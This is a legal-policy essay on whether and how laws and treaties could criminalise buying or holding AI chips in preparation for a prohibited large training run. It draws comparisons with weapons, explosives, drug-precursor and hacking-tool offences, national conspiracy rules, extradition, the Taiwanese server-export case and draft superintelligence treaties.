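Section 175(b) of Title 18, which Congress enacted in 2001, makes it a crime to knowingly possess a biological agent or toxin "of a type or in a quantity" that is not reasonably justified, under the circumstances, by protective work, genuine research or another peaceful purpose. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the owner planned to hurt anybody. The maximum sentence is ten years, but another subsection allows a life sentence if prosecutors prove that the agent was for use as a weapon.

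This offense would be powerful in a chip law because a prosecutor would only have to prove that a company had more accelerators than its business could justify, not that it planned a prohibited run. Its fairness would depend on whether anyone can determine how many chips a business needs.

It is sometimes possible to make a decent estimate of how many chips a company needs. Running a finished model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Suppose a company serves a chatbot with 70 billion parameters to 200 dentists, who each use 50,000 tokens a day. That takes 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP a day. An H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed delivers about 8.6 × 10^18 FLOP a day, so the company needs about a sixth of one chip, though it would be sensible to keep a whole server. If the dentists instead use AI agents that each process 10 million tokens a day, the company needs about 32 chips, or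 160 if it allows for busy hours with five times the average demand. The highest estimate is about a thousand times the lowest, but a stock of 5,000 chips would still be hard to justify.

The method does not work for many other owners. A company that rents out chips needs as many as its customers will pay for, and a laboratory doing lawful research can always use more. A startup might buy chips for customers it expects next year and, if those customers never come, have a surplus without any criminal plan.

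Governments had long experience of what chemical factories consume, and the Chemical Weapons Convention adds some fixed numbers. Member states must declare plants that make, process or consume more than one tonne of thiodiglycol in a year. For the most dangerous agents, such as sarin, a country may hold no more than one tonne in total for all permitted purposes. Inspectors use the declaration thresholds to decide where to look. Exceeding a threshold is not a crime in itself, so somebody must still judge whether the amount fits the purpose.

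A regulator could publish the typical number of chips for each kind of business, but it would have to revise the figures constantly. It could also agree on a number with each owner in advance, as part of a license. If it did neither, expert witnesses would argue about the right number at trial, and the owner would learn what the law allowed only from the verdict. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to understand, so a law that left the number to be settled at trial would be vulnerable.

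People with unusual purposes can come under suspicion, as the case of Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, suggests. When his wife died of heart failure in 2004, police at the house noticed laboratory equipment and harmless bacteria, which he used in exhibitions about biotechnology. Federal investigators looked for evidence of a section 175 offense. The grand jury did not charge him with a weapons crime, but it indicted him for mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained $256 worth of bacteria. A judge did not dismiss that case until 2008. A collector of old AI chips, or a fund that will not discuss its trading models, could face similar suspicion.

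### Parts, kits and crates

A stockpile of boxed AI chips is a set of parts, and gun law has struggled for decades with how to treat people who own weapon parts. Section 5845(f)(3) of the federal tax code defines "destructive device" to include a combination of parts "designed or intended" for converting something into a bomb or similar weapon, if a person could readily assemble one from them. Possessing such a device without registering it is punishable by up to ten years in prison.

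Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether the owner's intent can bring ordinary goods within this clause. In *United States v. Posnjak* (1972), the Second Circuit held that commercial dynamite with caps and fuses was not a destructive device, whatever the owner meant to do with it. The Fourth Circuit decided the same year, in *United States v. Morningstar*, that intent could make such materials a destructive device. In *United States v. Johnson* (1998), the Seventh Circuit held that intent is irrelevant if the parts are useful only for making a weapon, but that the prosecution can rely on proof of intent if they could also make something harmless.

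Accelerators would always be among the items that can be put to either harmless or harmful use. Under the approach in *Posnjak*, a chip statute with the same wording would almost never apply to them. Under the other approaches, the prosecutor would again have to look for messages and run plans as evidence of intent.

*United States v. Thompson/Center Arms Co.* (1992) is an even closer parallel, because the same parts could make a legal or an illegal object. The company sold a single-shot pistol with a kit containing a shoulder stock and a 21-inch barrel. Attaching both made an ordinary rifle, but attaching only the stock made a short-barreled rifle, which the law taxed and required the maker to register. The Supreme Court ruled five to four for the company. The plurality accepted that parts with no use except to make the restricted weapon would count as that weapon. The parts in this kit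 had an obvious lawful use, so the justices resolved doubt about the law's meaning in the company's favor.

A thousand networked H100s can likewise perform a four-week run that the draft treaty allows with approval, or a five-week run that it forbids. Under the reasoning in *Thompson/Center*, owning equipment capable of both would not count as having performed the forbidden run. Congress could cover ownership too, but it would have to write that into the statute.

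Prosecutors would find more help in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Some companies had been selling kits of gun parts without serial numbers or background checks. Federal law defines a firearm to include a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile, and in 2022 the agency that regulates guns applied this definition to certain kits. The Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the whole rule, seven to two. Justice Gorsuch described one kit, sold as "Buy Build Shoot", that someone who had never seen it before made into a working gun in 21 minutes with common tools. He accepted that other kits might be too incomplete to count as firearms, and left those for later cases.

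The regulators' test for "readily" is based on factors such as time, expertise, equipment and cost. A cluster still in crates fits that test poorly, because someone has to find a building with enough power and cooling, mount the servers, lay the network and test it all. Epoch AI's main scenario allows about three months for installation. A cluster that already runs a chatbot on a fast network comes much closer to meeting the test, because its engineers may need only to stop one program and start another, which could take less time than assembling the pistol.

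Yet readiness is a poor guide to guilt for computing hardware. A gun kit has almost no use except to become a gun, so a nearly complete kit is close to being a firearm. A wired cluster that serves paying customers is closer to a prohibited run than a warehouse of crated chips is, but its owner also has a far better explanation for having it. An offense based on readiness alone would fall hardest on operating businesses.

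The Sanders–Casar proposal uses a similar idea for models. In the sponsors' summary, superintelligence includes a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden capabilities, but it is unclear how easy the modification must be. If an engineer could add the missing ability with a week of further training on a few hundred chips, a court might look to *VanDerStok*. However, timing a novice's attempt to convert a model would not be a reliable test, because nobody can predict with much confidence what the model will learn.

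### Explosives in a garden shed

British law has a possession offense that falls between a flat ban and a crime of intent, in section 4(1) of the Explosive Substances Act 1883. Parliament passed the Act very quickly during a panic about Irish nationalist bombings. Anyone who makes or knowingly possesses an explosive substance in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion that it is not for a lawful purpose is guilty unless they can show that their purpose was lawful. "Explosive substance" includes the materials for making one, and the maximum sentence is now life imprisonment.

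The main modern authority is the UK Supreme Court's *R v Copeland* (2020). Chez Copeland, a young autistic man in Coventry, became fascinated by bomb disposal after watching the film *The Hurt Locker*. He bought chemicals online, and six or seven times he made small amounts of explosive and set them off, or tried to, in his back garden. In April 2018 police searched his home and found up to about 10 grams of HMTD, a high explosive that a spark or a knock can detonate. He also had manuals on making explosives.

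Copeland's defense was that he wanted to experiment and educate himself. The trial judge ruled before trial that this could not be a lawful object, and the Court of Appeal agreed. The Supreme Court disagreed by three to two. Lord Sales pointed to a long tradition of private experiment, which the explosives law of 1875 allowed for, as current regulations still do.

Much of the judgment would apply to chips. The accused has to prove a lawful purpose on the balance of probabilities, and the absence of a criminal purpose is not enough. But the purpose can be fairly general. Copeland did not have to say exactly how he would use the HMTD, so an owner who proved that his chips were for research would not need a detailed plan for each experiment. Breaking a licensing rule does not defeat the defense. The court relied on *R v Fegan*, a Northern Irish case about a man who kept a pistol without a certificate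 because neighbors had threatened his family. On that reasoning, the owner of 50 undeclared H100s could be guilty of not declaring them and still have a lawful purpose.

The defense fails, however, if part of the object is unlawful. Lord Sales added that an obvious risk to other people could make the object of an innocent-sounding experiment unlawful. A developer who honestly wanted to advance science, but planned to do it with a run five times over the limit, would therefore have no defense.

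This offense is harsher than section 57 of the Terrorism Act, under which the accused need only raise evidence of an innocent purpose. A trading company with invoices could probably satisfy a jury. Someone who bought chips two years ago because they were cheap, and has done nothing with them since, might struggle to prove any purpose at all. The defense is not easy to use even with explosives. In *Flint & Anor, R v*, the Court of Appeal warned of the difficulties in establishing it when considering two men who were convicted before *Copeland* and also said they had been experimenting.

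### Drug ingredients and split orders

American drug law combines several kinds of offense for the same goods. Section 841(c) of Title 21 concerns "listed chemicals", such as the ephedrine in some medicines, which illegal laboratories turn into methamphetamine. It makes it a crime to:

- possess a listed chemical with intent to make an illegal drug
- possess or distribute one while knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe, that someone will use it for that
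- split a transaction into amounts small enough to avoid the record-keeping rules, with the intent to evade them.

The maximum is 20 years for the first two if the chemical is on the stricter of two lists, and 10 years for splitting.

Sellers worry most about the phrase "reasonable cause to believe", because a careless shopkeeper could go to prison for decades if it means what a sensible person would have suspected. The Tenth Circuit, in *United States v. Saffo* (2000), tied the phrase to what the particular defendant knew and came close to requiring actual knowledge. The Ninth Circuit required less in *United States v. Kaur* (2004), accepting that a defendant could be guilty if she knew facts that would have made a reasonable person aware of the illegal use. The difference would matter to a cloud company that saw an unusually large job and a customer with vague answers, but didn't draw the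 conclusion that a jury later thought obvious.

The rule on split orders would be easier to adapt. Suppose sellers had to report every sale of more than 16 accelerators, and a buyer placed ten orders for 15 each through different companies. The prosecutor would have to prove that the buyer was trying to avoid the reports, but not what the chips were for. Ten nearly identical orders would be strong evidence of that intent. Splitting orders also has fewer innocent explanations than owning 150 chips, though a buyer who wanted to hide the purchase from competitors might violate the rule.

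Congress went further with cold medicine. Since 2006, a person who knowingly buys more than 9 grams of pseudoephedrine at retail within 30 days commits a federal offense, even if the medicine is for legitimate use. An adult who took the maximum daily dose of 240 milligrams for 30 days would consume 7.2 grams of the usual salt, which contains about 5.9 grams of pseudoephedrine itself. The limit is about 50 percent higher than that. Because a person can use only so much decongestant, lawmakers could set a limit that rarely affects honest customers, but they have no comparable basis for a limit on chips. The penalty for a first offense is also modest, at up to a year in prison, which makes the occasional unfair case easier to tolerate.

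### Tools made for crime

Software has the same problem as hardware, since an intruder and a network's own security team may use the same program to test the network for weak points. In 2007 Germany added section 202c to its Criminal Code, which covers making, obtaining or distributing computer programs whose purpose is to commit data espionage or data interception. Security specialists feared that the section would make criminals of them. A manager at a security company, a university teacher and a private computer user challenged it in the Federal Constitutional Court.

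In May 2009 the court declined to hear their complaints because it read the law as posing no threat to them. The law covers a program only if someone developed or altered it with the aim of committing these crimes, and only if that aim was outwardly apparent. Being suitable for crime, or even especially suitable, is not enough. The court also considered testers who obtain real malware to check a client's defenses. A tester who does this with the client's consent is not preparing a crime and so lacks the necessary intent.

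A chip law on this model would not cover accelerators. Nvidia did not design the H100 for prohibited training runs, and the law would not cover the chip just because it is excellent for them. The law could still cover a tool whose outward features reveal its purpose, such as a modified server controller advertised as hiding training from inspectors.

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law on April 29, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Bill 2025* page. It bans articles used in serious crime, according to an official factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Among these articles, Forbes Solicitors' *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists signal jammers and other electronic devices for stealing cars, and SIM farms, which hold many SIM cards and can send fraudulent texts to thousands of people.

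The two groups of devices require different proof, at least as the government drafted the bill. For car-theft devices, prosecutors must show circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion of use in vehicle crime, and the owner must then show otherwise. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The bill defined a SIM farm as a device that can use five or more SIM cards, and made possession an offense unless the owner had a good reason or lawful authority. Some businesses have good reasons, such as providing internet access on trains. The only penalty for possessing a SIM farm was a fine.

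The SIM farm rule is probably the closest existing equivalent to a cap on private accelerators. It sets a numerical limit that applies at first regardless of the owner's plans, but the owner can then offer an explanation. The penalty is low because the rule can apply to people who have harmed nobody. An accelerator cap with the same structure should not carry a sentence meant for people trying to build superintelligence.

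The same Act has an offense for AI models made to generate sexual images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years, according to *Legislation* (2026), a summary on a safeguarding blog. As introduced, the offense covered creating, possessing or supplying anything "made or adapted" for that use. That wording covers a general image model that someone has retrained on abuse images, but not one that could merely be misused to produce such images. In November 2025 the government announced a way for approved organizations to legally test whether models can produce them.

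This offence shows that a legislature can punish possession of a model directly. It offers little guidance on hardware, because the offender may need only one graphics card, and Parliament did not restrict those. The definition works because adapting a model for this purpose leaves evidence in the training data and in the model's output. By contrast, a prohibited training run may use the same text and code as a lawful one and differ only in length.

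### What accelerators lack

Legislatures and courts accept possession offenses for some of these goods, apparently because the goods are dangerous in themselves, have few lawful users, or were designed for a forbidden use.

| Item | Dangerous in itself | Few lawful users | Made for a forbidden use | What the prosecution must show about purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing separate |
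| Ricin, a plant toxin | Yes | Yes | No | No reasonable peaceful justification for the type or amount |
| HMTD | Yes | Yes | No | Reasonable suspicion, after which the owner must prove a lawful object |
| Pseudoephedrine | Hardly | No | No | Intent, knowledge or reasonable cause to believe, but nothing for retail purchases over 9 grams |
| Car-theft device | No | Usually | Often | Reasonable suspicion, after which the owner must answer it |
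| Accelerator | No | No | No | No general offense exists |

The danger of an item justifies punishing people who possess it with harmless motives. Copeland's HMTD put his neighbors at some risk even if he only wanted to learn. A warehouse of H100s puts nobody at risk until someone connects them and trains something dangerous. The case for punishing an owner who never meant to train anything is therefore weaker than the case for punishing a careless explosives hobbyist, however great the later harm could be.

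How rare chip owners are can depend on the law's threshold. Few organizations can afford enough chips to reach 10^26 FLOP in a year, and requiring each of them to have a license would be only slightly more unusual than licensing reactors. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover anyone with as few as 80 H100s, and such owners are not rare.

At present, the same H100 can train models and run finished ones, so a prosecutor can infer almost nothing about the owner's purpose from the type of chip. That could change if processors built mainly for running finished models, which companies already sell, took over most of that work. Large stocks of chips suited to training would then have fewer innocent explanations, and a rule based on chip type as well as quantity might become workable.

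## How national laws differ and what a treaty could require

A developer can buy AI chips in one country, install them in a second and start the training run from a third. Even if all three belonged to a treaty that banned runs above 10^24 FLOP, each would apply its own rules on preparation. Suppose a founder working alone buys 1,000 H100s and has a written plan to use them for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The purchase could already be a crime in China, but it would be lawful in England and probably in the United States.

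### Preparation as a general crime

Under article 22 of China's Criminal Law, a person commits a crime by preparing tools or creating conditions in order to commit another crime. The article applies to intentional crimes in general, so if China banned large training runs, it would not need a separate rule on preparation. Buying chips for a banned run would easily fit the definition.

The statute softens this rule considerably. Courts may reduce the sentence for preparation or impose none, and article 13 excludes clearly minor conduct that does little harm. Under article 24, a court must exempt from punishment anyone who voluntarily gives up the plan before causing damage, so a founder who canceled the run and sold the chips would be safer in China than in an American federal court. Chinese prosecutors also use article 22 sparingly, mostly for crimes such as murder and robbery. In 2015 the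 legislature added a separate offense of preparing for terrorism, with its own sentences, although article 22 already covered much of that conduct.

Article 30 of Russia's Criminal Code has a similar definition, which includes obtaining the means for a crime and finding accomplices. But preparation is punishable only if the planned crime is grave or especially grave, which for intentional crimes means a maximum sentence of more than five years. The sentence for preparation can be at most half the maximum for the completed crime. If Russia punished a forbidden run with up to five years in prison, buying the chips for it would not be a crime. If the maximum were 20 years, as Sanders and Casar propose, the buyer could face up to ten.

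### Agreements and criminal groups

Germany, France and Japan punish a person acting alone for preparing certain crimes, such as terrorism in Germany and France or murder in Japan. Their more general rules require at least two people.

Section 30(2) of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime to agree to commit a felony, even if nobody has bought anything. German law defines a felony as a crime with a minimum sentence of at least one year, so the section would not cover an agreement to violate an AI training ban that carried a maximum sentence of ten years but no minimum.

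France's offense of criminal association, in article 450-1 of its Penal Code, requires a group or agreement to prepare an offense punishable by at least five years in prison, and at least one material act of preparation. Two founders who agreed on a forbidden run and then paid for chips would probably meet both conditions. A member who reports the group before any prosecution begins, and allows the others to be identified, is exempt from punishment. This gives an engineer with doubts a much clearer way to avoid punishment than American federal law does.

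Japan passed its law in 2017, partly to join the UN convention on organized crime. Two or more people commit an offense if they plan a crime on the law's list as part of the activities of a terrorist group or other organized criminal group, and one of them makes preparations, such as arranging money or goods. Buying chips would count as preparation. But the group's common purpose must be to commit listed crimes, so an ordinary AI company whose managers approved one forbidden training run would probably not qualify. Parliament would also have to add violations of the training ban to the list.

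American and English conspiracy rules cover a wider range of target offenses than these three, and England doesn't require an overt act. English law also goes further against suppliers. Under section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person who does something that could help with an offense, believing that it will help and that somebody will commit the offense, can be guilty even if nobody commits it. A cloud company that rented out a cluster believing that the customer would exceed the limit could therefore be guilty before the run began, unless it could show that it had acted reasonably. Knowledge alone would usually not be enough for an American conspiracy conviction.

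The table is for a case in which prosecutors can prove the plan, and each country bans the run itself but has no special offense of preparing for one.

| Country | Lone founder who buys the chips | Two founders who agree on the run, then buy | Condition the training ban must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, though perhaps without punishment | Yes | An intentional crime |
| Russia | Yes | Yes | Maximum sentence above five years |
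| Germany | No | Yes | Minimum sentence of at least one year |
| France | No | Probably yes | Maximum sentence of at least five years |
| Japan | No | Only if the group exists to commit listed crimes | A place on the list |
| United States | Probably not | Yes | Any federal offense |
| England | No | Yes | Any offense |

In several countries, the sentence for a completed run therefore determines whether anyone can go to prison for preparing one. If negotiators agreed on a five-year maximum, the French rule would cover preparation but the Russian one would not, and the negotiators might not realize this. A ten-year maximum with a one-year minimum would meet the conditions in Russia, Germany and France, but a mandatory minimum would be harsh for a run slightly over the limit.

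National laws could also diverge when the treaty limit changes. Suppose the treaty's administrator used the emergency power that Scher and colleagues propose to lower the threshold to 5 × 10^23 FLOP for 30 days. A country whose criminal statute referred to "the current treaty limit" would have a new crime the same day. A country whose statute specified 10^24 FLOP would need new legislation, which would probably not pass until the 30 days were over. A company with offices in both countries that was preparing a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP could therefore be planning a crime in only one of them.

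### The Taiwanese server case

On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung charged nine people over the export of AI servers to China, including an Nvidia manager surnamed Chang and two people from Super Micro. The case shows how prosecutors can bring other charges when the export itself isn't a crime. *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) reports that eight of them face charges of breach of trust and document forgery, and that the ninth is charged over money allegedly taken from a distributor. The charges against the ninth fall under Taiwan's Securities and Exchange Act, according to the broadcaster SET (三立新聞網, *輝達資深經理、美超微內鬼助攻！非法轉賣B300伺服器到中國起訴9人*, 2026).

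The defendants allegedly deceived the manufacturers. According to 王 (2026), in *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴*, a report for Taiwan's Central News Agency, customers had to be on an Nvidia whitelist and could not resell the servers, and an order of eight or more required a site inspection. Prosecutors say the defendants knew that the data center named as the site for the 130 servers lacked the power and bandwidth to run them. Chang allegedly emailed senior people at Nvidia to say the inspection was complete, and hid that the money came from a Chinese company.

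Seventy-four servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Customs officers stopped the other 56. If each of the 74 held the standard eight chips and their owner connected them all on one fast network, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three weeks. The charges, like those in the American smuggling cases, don't depend on a plan to do this. Prosecutors are seeking the maximum sentence of five years in prison for Chang and three others.

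None of the reported charges is for breaking American export rules. Two months before the indictment, Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that Taiwan did not treat unauthorized exports of AI chips to China as a crime. Officials warned sellers that they might be violating American rules, but prosecutors could charge them only under other local laws, which can make prosecution harder. Taiwan did have a blacklist of companies, such as Huawei, that its firms could not supply without permission.

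The breach-of-trust charge concerns an employee's duty to the employer, so it depends on Nvidia's own sales rules. If Nvidia had approved the sale knowing where the servers were going, the charge would probably have failed, even if the American government had objected.

Taiwan is now closing this gap. The government is adding AI servers and the latest chips to its list of controlled exports, according to the October 2026 Tom's Hardware article *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. Once the change takes effect, smugglers will face up to five years in prison under the Foreign Trade Act, a fine of around $92,500, or both. In November, the economy ministry was still planning to align its rules with the American Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology (Chuang,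 2026, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*).

### Double criminality

A country will usually extradite a suspect to another only if the alleged conduct is a crime in both, and often only if it carries at least a year in prison in each. Lawyers call this double criminality. Courts generally compare the conduct, so the two offenses need not have the same name.

The United States sought to extradite Ian Norris, the British former chief executive of the engineering company Morgan Crucible, for price fixing and for obstructing the investigation. In *Norris v Government of the United States of America* (2008), the House of Lords held that he could not be extradited for price fixing, because it had not in itself been a crime in England when he allegedly did it. Obstruction was a crime in both countries, and he eventually stood trial in the United States on the obstruction charges.

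A Canadian judge reached a different result in 2020 in the case of Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer. American prosecutors accused her of deceiving the bank HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran, which put the bank at risk of breaking American sanctions. Canada had no equivalent sanctions, but the judge held that the essence of the allegation was fraud, which is a crime in Canada. Meng went home in 2021 after a deal with the American prosecutors, before Canada had decided whether to surrender her.

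Taiwan has no extradition treaty with the United States, but suppose the Keelung defendants had been in a country with such a treaty and the same criminal law as Taiwan. An American request based only on the missing export license would fail, as the price-fixing charge did in *Norris*. A request based on forged papers and lies to Nvidia might succeed, as in Meng's case. Under the rule of specialty, the United States could then normally try them only for the offenses covered by the surrender, so it might convict them of the lies but not of the unlicensed export.

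The requirement that conduct be a crime in both countries would also protect the lone founder with 1,000 H100s. If the founder was in England and China charged them with preparation, an English court would probably find that the purchase was merely preparatory and therefore not a crime in England. Two founders who had agreed to carry out the training run would be easier to extradite, because both countries could punish them, although for different offenses.

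Treaties can deal with differences in how countries name and define these offenses. The extradition treaty between the United States and Italy expressly covers both American conspiracy and Italian criminal association. The UN Convention against Corruption treats double criminality as satisfied whenever the conduct is a crime in both countries, whatever each calls it. Neither provision helps if one of the countries doesn't punish the conduct.

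Cross-border plans can be hard to prosecute even when no one needs to be extradited. Agreeing in England to carry out a training run in another country is a criminal conspiracy only if the run would be a crime in both places. If the other country stayed out of the treaty and allowed the run, the planners in England would probably not be guilty of conspiracy unless Parliament had extended the ban to runs abroad.

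### Treaties that already cover early conduct

The Nuclear Terrorism Convention of 2005 requires each party to punish anyone who unlawfully possesses radioactive material or a nuclear device and intends to cause death, serious injury, or substantial damage to property or the environment. It also covers attempts, so someone who tries to buy the material with that intent should be guilty in every party state, whatever that state's general rules on preparation. A state that holds a suspect and refuses to extradite must submit the case to its own prosecutors.

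A similar clause could cover anyone who acquires accelerators intending to carry out a prohibited training run. The lone founder would then be guilty in every country in the table whose legislature passed the law the treaty required, though prosecutors would still have to prove intent.

The 1988 UN drug convention requires parties to punish people who make, transport or distribute equipment or materials, even ordinary ones, knowing that they are for illegal drug production. Parties must also punish people who possess such things with the same knowledge, but only subject to their constitutional principles and the basic concepts of their legal systems. The convention lets courts infer knowledge from objective circumstances. Under a chip treaty on this model, a seller who knew what the founder was planning would be committing a crime in every party state, but countries with constitutional objections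 could still treat the founder's own possession as lawful.

The UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime, adopted in 2000, lets governments choose between two legal traditions. They may make it a crime to agree with others to commit a serious crime, or to take part knowingly in the activities of an organized criminal group, or both. A crime is serious if its maximum sentence is at least four years in prison. Countries that choose the first option may also require an overt act or the involvement of an organized criminal group. Under that option, the people who agree must be seeking a financial or other material benefit. A startup that hoped to sell a forbidden model would meet that condition, but researchers who wanted to build a superintelligence for its own sake might not. Neither option covers a person who acts alone.

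The UN Security Council can bind all member states without waiting for each to ratify a treaty. Its resolution 1373, adopted after the attacks of September 11, 2001, requires states to treat the planning and preparation of terrorist acts as serious crimes. The resolution does not define terrorism, so national offenses still differ widely. Resolution 1540, from 2004, is more precise and requires laws that prohibit private persons and groups from acquiring, possessing or developing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or attempting to. Governments must also control exports and certain other transfers of related materials, and may enforce those controls with criminal or civil penalties.

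AI chips are more like the materials used to make weapons than the weapons themselves. A resolution following the same pattern could require every country to punish forbidden training runs and attempts at them, and to license the chip trade under penalties of its own choosing. Russia, Britain and France could each veto such a resolution in the Security Council, as could the United States and China, which would lead the coalition that Scher and colleagues propose.

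### What the draft AI treaties leave open

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a draft treaty closely related to the one by Scher and colleagues. Under its Article I, a government may not develop or deploy superintelligence, or "seek to develop or deploy" it, and must "prohibit and prevent all such development" within its jurisdiction. The word "seek" suggests that a government could breach the treaty before it had trained anything. It is less clear that the government must also stop private companies from seeking to develop superintelligence, since the second duty mentions only development.

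The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this doubt. Each party must pass criminal laws that prohibit people on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids the state to do. Scher and colleagues cite the American law that carried out this duty as a precedent for restricting private industry. The same law created the chemical weapons offense used against Carol Anne Bond. If the AI drafts had a similar clause, countries would have to apply "seek" to individuals too. That could be very broad. Many AI companies openly aim to build AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks, so a crime of seeking to build superintelligence might apply to them even before they bought any chips.

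The drafts are more specific about training and hardware, but their duties still fall on governments. A government may not permit training runs above the limit and must report and halt any it discovers. It must locate clusters above the 16-chip cap within 120 days and move them into declared facilities. It must also give 14 days' notice before anyone transfers AI chips. A country could enforce these rules by making an unreported purchase a crime whatever the buyer intended, by fining the seller, or by confiscating the chips. Any of these would comply with the text, so the same purchase could still lead to prison in one party state and a fine in another.

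In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, the clearest instruction on penalties covers restricted research, such as work on more efficient training methods. Article IX requires each country to penalize this research and to change its statutes if necessary. The penalties must be proportionate and strong enough to deter, but need not be criminal. The draft has no matching clause for people who exceed the compute limit or hide chips. Its ban on assisting prohibited research, including by procuring or providing chips, also binds only governments and doesn't mention training runs.

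Plans and attempts do appear elsewhere in the text. Article X protects whistleblowers who report "actual, attempted, or planned violations", including concealed chips. Article XII allows countries to act against anyone who "imminently intends" to carry out activities aimed at superintelligence in breach of the treaty. As a last resort, they may seize the chips or attack the data center. An owner's preparations could therefore justify a military strike under the draft, although no clause expressly requires the owner's country to criminalize them. If domestic police could arrest the owner earlier, governments would have less reason to consider force.

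A note to *Article IX* from If Anyone Builds It suggests that countries might explore extending crimes against humanity to a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop" superintelligence at the expense of the people of Earth. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, a crime against humanity must be part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. Buying chips or training a model does not meet that requirement, so the statute would need an amendment. Even then, an attempt requires a substantial step that begins the crime's execution, and the statute has no general offense of preparation. It does punish planning and preparing a war of aggression, but only by people who can control or direct a state's actions. The United States and China have not joined the court.

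Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but would probably not be a party to the treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan considers itself bound by the principles of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without belonging to it, and accepts inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI. It would have to cover criminal law and extradition as well as inspections. Otherwise, a seller in Taiwan could help with a forbidden training run abroad and face only whatever charges Taiwanese law provided.

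## Arguments for and against punishing early

The draft treaties leave each government to decide whether someone who buys chips for a forbidden training run should face prison, a fine or only the loss of the chips. The answer depends partly on the consequences of waiting to act and partly on whether it is fair for a state to punish someone who has not yet harmed anyone. Economists have worked mainly on the first question and philosophers on the second. Most of them were writing about bombs, guns and burglaries, so applying their arguments to AI chips takes some guesswork.

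### Why a government might not wait

The first argument for punishing early is that the harm could be irreversible. Scher and colleagues think a superintelligent system could permanently disempower humanity, which would make later prosecution impossible. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Nuclear power regulators already impose strict rules against risks hundreds of times smaller. However, the survey was about advanced AI in general, and a single training run slightly above a legal limit would usually carry far less risk.

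Another reason to punish early is that a forbidden training run could finish before a court could stop it. A developer with 100,000 H100s could finish one in hours, which may be less time than a prosecutor needs to draft an application and find a judge. Even a run of several weeks would finish long before a criminal trial. A court could still punish the developer, but it could not recover the model once someone had copied it.

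Hardware is also easier to find than code. A large cluster needs thousands of specialized chips, but training code fits on a laptop, and the decision to start a training run may exist only in a conversation. A government that ignored the hardware might therefore learn nothing until the run had started. This is a good reason to track chips but a weaker one to imprison their owners, because finding a cluster does not reveal its purpose.

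In *The Scope of Serious Crime and Preventive Justice*, Sorell defends very intrusive preventive measures, including crimes of preparation, against the most serious offenses, such as terrorist mass killing. But he objects when governments stretch the idea of serious crime to cover much lesser wrongs. His argument would plausibly cover someone who meant to build a superintelligence knowing that it might kill everybody, but it would not cover a university laboratory that planned to exceed the compute limit by a fifth.

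### Crimes that come before any harm

Many liberal philosophers hold that the state should punish people only for wrongfully harming others. Attempted murder is an awkward case for this view, because the victim may be unhurt and may never learn of the attempt. These philosophers usually respond by letting the state also punish conduct that risks harm.

Husak, in *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses*, argues that extending punishment from causing harm to risking it greatly expands what the state may punish. Even dropping out of school could count as risking harm, since people who leave early may be more likely to victimize others. By that standard, buying a single AI chip would count too. Limiting the rule to unreasonable risks helps, but someone must then weigh the buyer's interests against everyone else's.

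Husak also points out that every charge of attempt names the crime attempted, whereas a ban on simple possession may not make clear which harm it is meant to prevent. If Congress made it a crime to keep 17 H100s in an unmonitored building, the law might be meant to prevent superintelligence, smaller unapproved training runs, smuggling or just inconvenience to inspectors. A judge would need to know which before deciding whether five years in prison was excessive.

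Husak accepts some such offenses, including attempts and the possession of burglar's tools. In his later book *Overcriminalization* (2008), he sets conditions for crimes of risk. The risk must be substantial, and the law must reduce it. The state must also be entitled to punish people who cause the feared harm directly, and the defendant must bear some blame with respect to that harm. Imprisoning someone whose company ran a chatbot on 50 undeclared chips would fail the last condition, but imprisoning a founder who bought the chips in order to break the limit could satisfy all four.

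Andrew von Hirsch, another philosopher of criminal law, raised a related problem in a 1996 essay on "remote" harms, meaning those that occur only if someone makes a further choice. In his view, lawmakers must weigh how likely and how serious the harm is against the value of the conduct, and must also ask whether this person can fairly be held responsible for the harm. Suppose a dealer sells 500 H100s to a company whose directors decide a year later to carry out a forbidden run. The dealer could have foreseen that some customer might do this, but did nothing to encourage the decision. A similar objection applies to punishing a buyer who has not yet decided what to do, because the harm still depends on the buyer's own later choice.

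Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner, who both taught criminal law at Oxford, offer a partial answer in *Preventive Justice* (2014). They accept that the state's duty to protect people from harm can justify some preventive offenses. In their view, a person should normally be held responsible for someone else's future act only after becoming involved in it, for instance by encouraging or assisting it, but may also be responsible for a foreseeable act that they had an obligation to prevent. A licensed chip dealer could have such an obligation. The law could then fairly penalize the dealer for failing to check a customer, without treating the dealer as a participant in the training run.

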